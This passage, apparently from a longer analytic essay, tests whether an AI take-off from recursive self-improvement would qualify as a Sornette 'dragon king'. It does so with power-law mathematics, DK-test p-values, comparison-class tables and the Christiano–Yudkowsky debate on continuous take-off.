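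They expect the result to be a phase transition or tipping point. They recommend looking for warning signs similar to critical slowing down and deliberately keeping some obstacles in place, such as compulsory delays before AI systems carry out irreversible decisions.

This account meets the mechanism criterion in spirit, but the mechanism is not recursive self-improvement. AI could destabilise societies through the conflicts that Sornette and colleagues describe without ever speeding up AI research, and even an enormous speed-up need not cause those conflicts. They also date a global change of regime to about 2050, give or take 20 years. That date comes from earlier work on population, the economy and technology, including Johansen and Sornette's estimate of 2052, so it is not separate evidence about AI.

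In an interview, Peter Hinssen's *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, Sornette does use the term for AI, and he expects three dragon kings:

- a crash in AI investments
- a payoff one or two decades later, when people find uses for the data centres and knowledge that the boom left behind
- a new role for humanity once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet

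He compares the payoff to the dot-com boom, which left behind far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Companies such as Google and Amazon later built on it.

Only the crash could easily be tested as an outlier, because there have been many earlier falls in share prices to compare it with. Testing the payoff would require a list of comparable payoffs, and nobody has a scale for humanity's role in the world. Sornette would bet any amount on a serious crash but won't name a date. His method for bubbles estimates when a bubble will end, not whether it will end in a crash, so his confidence must come from something else, such as the history of railways and the internet.

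### The power law in a hyperbola

The outlier criterion is harder to meet, because a hyperbola produces its own power law. The solution of dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) can be written as

A = A₀(T/τ)^(1/ε),

where τ is the time left until the singularity and T is the time that was left at the start, when A was A₀. Suppose someone checks A at a random moment during those T months, with every moment equally likely.

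1. A exceeds a level x whenever τ is less than T(A₀/x)^ε.
2. Dividing this by T gives the share of the time that A spends above x, which is (A₀/x)^ε.

This is a pure power law with exponent μ = ε. With Chan and colleagues' ε of 0.39, A spends 41% of the time above ten times its starting level, 17% above 100 times and 7% above 1,000 times.

The hyperbola that starts at 1 and reaches infinity after 24 months has a level of 24 one month before the singularity, 12 two months before, and 8, 6 and 4.8 at three, four and five months before. The highest monthly value is twice the second, three times the third and four times the fourth, as with city sizes that follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The last value fits the same power law as the others, so it is not a dragon king.

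The DK-test, which compares the gap at the top with the gaps lower down, confirms this. For 23 monthly values up to one month before the singularity, the p-value is 0.49, far above the cut-off of 0.10. This p-value is the same for every ε because the exponent cancels out. When ε is 0.39, the last value is almost six times the one before, but a power law with an exponent this small predicts gaps that large. If observations stop earlier, the highest levels are missing, and the last values look too small for a power law instead of too large.

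Sornette's *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* gives the general rule that if a quantity is equally likely to take any value near zero, raising it to the power −1/α produces a power-law tail with exponent α. For the hyperbola, the quantity is the time left and α is ε. Sornette used the rule to answer a claim that hospital waiting lists regulate themselves. The claim rested on a power law in the lists' relative changes, but that power law appears simply because some changes are divided by very small numbers.

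Sornette (1994), in *Sweeping of an instability*, made a similar point about systems that move slowly towards a breakdown. Their fluctuations grow as the breakdown gets closer, and combining measurements from the whole approach can produce a power law. He argued that many researchers had mistaken such power laws for signs of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself permanently at the edge of instability. Marković and Gros likewise conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether observed power laws come from such a state.

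In AI, a high level lying on the same power law as the lower ones would not show that progress was ordinary or that the high level was unpredictable. The black-swan argument is that extreme events are unpredictable because they come from the same distribution as smaller ones. But the levels on a hyperbola come in order, so anyone who knew the curve could predict the next one. A sampled hyperbola is therefore not a black swan, because it is predictable, and not a dragon king in Sornette's sense, because it is not an outlier.

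### A landslide that left its own power law

A single process can still produce outliers if its growth law changes. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) treats the velocities of one landslide, measured at different times, as the population. At Preonzo, in Switzerland, the slope moved in episodes for years and then accelerated until it collapsed in May 2012. The large velocities late in this record deviated from the power law that the earlier ones followed, and the paper classes them as dragon kings.

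A single hyperbola would have given a single power law, so a break of this kind points to a change in how the slope was moving. The curve that fits the velocities before the collapse does have two branches. The distribution of velocities also shifted gradually before the collapse, which suggests that monitoring could give warning. But the landslide slowed temporarily from 7 to 11 May, just before it collapsed, so anyone relying only on its latest speed might have been wrongly reassured.

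The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose software efficiency has doubled every 4.5 months for years before a loop with an ε of 0.39 starts. After 17.3 months of the loop, A has risen 512-fold, about 36 times the roughly 14-fold rise the old trend would have given. If the same hyperbola had held from the beginning, a forecaster who had fitted it correctly would find no excess. The landslide also had a long record of ordinary movements for comparison, whereas the record of AI progress is short and already contains at least one change of pace, from the arrival of reasoning models.

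### The choice of comparison class

The result also depends on which events count as ordinary. Sornette argues for measuring whole market declines instead of daily losses because "by cutting the mammoth in pieces, we only observe mice." By the same logic, an entire take-off should count as one event. We would then compare it with other technologies, most of which presumably have an r below 1 or no strong loop from better products to more researchers.

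In a hypothetical example, AI improves a millionfold in ten years, while seven other technologies improve by much smaller factors. The DK-test can use either the improvement factors or the number of doublings. The threshold is a twofold improvement, or one doubling.

| Measure of size | AI | Other technologies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of improvement | about 1 million | 16, 8, 5.7, 4, 3, 2.6, 2.3 | 0.002 |
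| Number of doublings | 20 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 0.21 |

AI is clearly a dragon king by the first measure but not by the second, though both describe the same improvements. Some changes of scale, such as squaring every factor, leave the p-value unchanged, because squaring doubles all the gaps between logarithms. But taking logarithms changes the result. Researchers already use both kinds of scale for AI, since the Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly logarithmic and METR's time horizon is not.

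Rescaling matters less when a hyperbola is compared with its own past. If A is replaced by its logarithm, the share of time spent above a given level falls exponentially with that level instead of as a power of it. This changes the shape of the distribution, but the last values still lie on it.

The result also depends on how far the loop runs. If AI improved only 32-fold before reaching a limit, the p-value in the first row would be 0.56, so a loop with the right mechanism can still end too early to stand out.

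Other comparison classes would give other answers. An AI-driven change would be ordinary among Hanson's changes of economic era if it were the same size, since each of those made growth roughly a hundred times as fast. If several companies each went through an explosion, each explosion would have peers. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest combining dragon kings from different time series to get enough cases for study, but this requires first deciding that the cases belong together.

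Sornette says that no single method can diagnose dragon kings and that researchers need a range of tools, sometimes including new measures. This is reasonable when exploring an unfamiliar system, but it makes a dragon-king claim hard to refute, because someone who finds no outlier can always try another measure. A useful prediction about AI would need to specify the measure, the comparison class and the threshold before the growth occurred.

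### Four possible courses of AI progress

The table applies the criteria to four kinds of growth. The p-values come from the DK-test on 23 monthly values. In the one-off speed-up, the growth rate doubles halfway through. In the double exponential, log A doubles every 6.4 months, which is the long-run pace of Chan and colleagues' loop when the loop has a three-month delay.

| Growth | Keeps amplifying itself | Singularity | p-value against its own past |
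|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential throughout | No | No | 0.92 |
| One-off speed-up | No | No | 0.88 |
| Double exponential | Yes | No | 0.72 |
| Hyperbola | Yes | Yes | 0.49 |

None of the four curves produces an outlier relative to its own earlier values. The values in a rising series depend on one another, which breaks an assumption of the test, so these numbers only describe the shapes of the curves. By the usual cut-offs, the last value of the exponential would count as a "negative dragon king". However, a double exponential in which log A doubled in less than about 1.8 months would pass the test, with a p-value below 0.10, even though it would still have no singularity.

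Exponential growth fails the mechanism criterion, however fast it is. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months for ten years, it would improve about 100-million-fold and be an even more extreme outlier relative to the seven invented technologies than the AI in the example, but it would still not be a dragon king.

The one-off speed-up is a borderline case. Pisarenko and Sornette describe a dragon king as the product of a rare change of regime or an amplification in an otherwise steady process. A new training method that permanently doubled the pace of progress would be a change of regime. But it would meet Sornette and Ouillon's definition, which depends on an amplifying mechanism, only if the faster progress kept speeding itself up. The stricter definition is more useful here, because every important invention might qualify under the looser one.

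The double exponential and the hyperbola both meet the mechanism criterion if the loop crossed its threshold during the take-off. Requiring a singularity as well would be a mistake because, given Ord's result on minimum generation times, it would exclude almost any loop engineers could build, including some that would change the world within months.

Neither curve qualifies as a dragon king by its shape alone. A hyperbola that has held with the same ε since AI research began involves no new mechanism, and its extreme values lie on the trend. To tell the two histories apart, researchers would need to know whether the feedback grew stronger as AI took over research, and the curve can show this only indirectly.

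### Continuous and discontinuous take-off

AI researchers have long argued about a related question, whether a take-off would be continuous. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a take-off should count as "slow" if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts there would be such a warning, since he thinks AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before output accelerates much.

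Hyperbolic growth in world output usually counts as a slow take-off under Christiano's test, even though it heads towards a singularity. Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, so if ε is 1, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. Even if ε is 2, the one-year doubling begins only when the four-year doubling has ended.

But the test concerns the whole economy. On Chan and colleagues' timetable, software could go from today's pace to a singularity in 19 months, which may be too short for world output to complete a four-year doubling first. The same loop could then look discontinuous to economists who saw only annual output, even if it looked continuous to engineers who measured software efficiency every week.

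The disagreement affects whether a take-off would meet the outlier criterion. A jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects would lie far above the earlier trend in output, while the growth Christiano expects could stay on a smooth curve. The disagreement matters much less for the mechanism criterion, because AI that speeds up AI research could be the cause in both cases.
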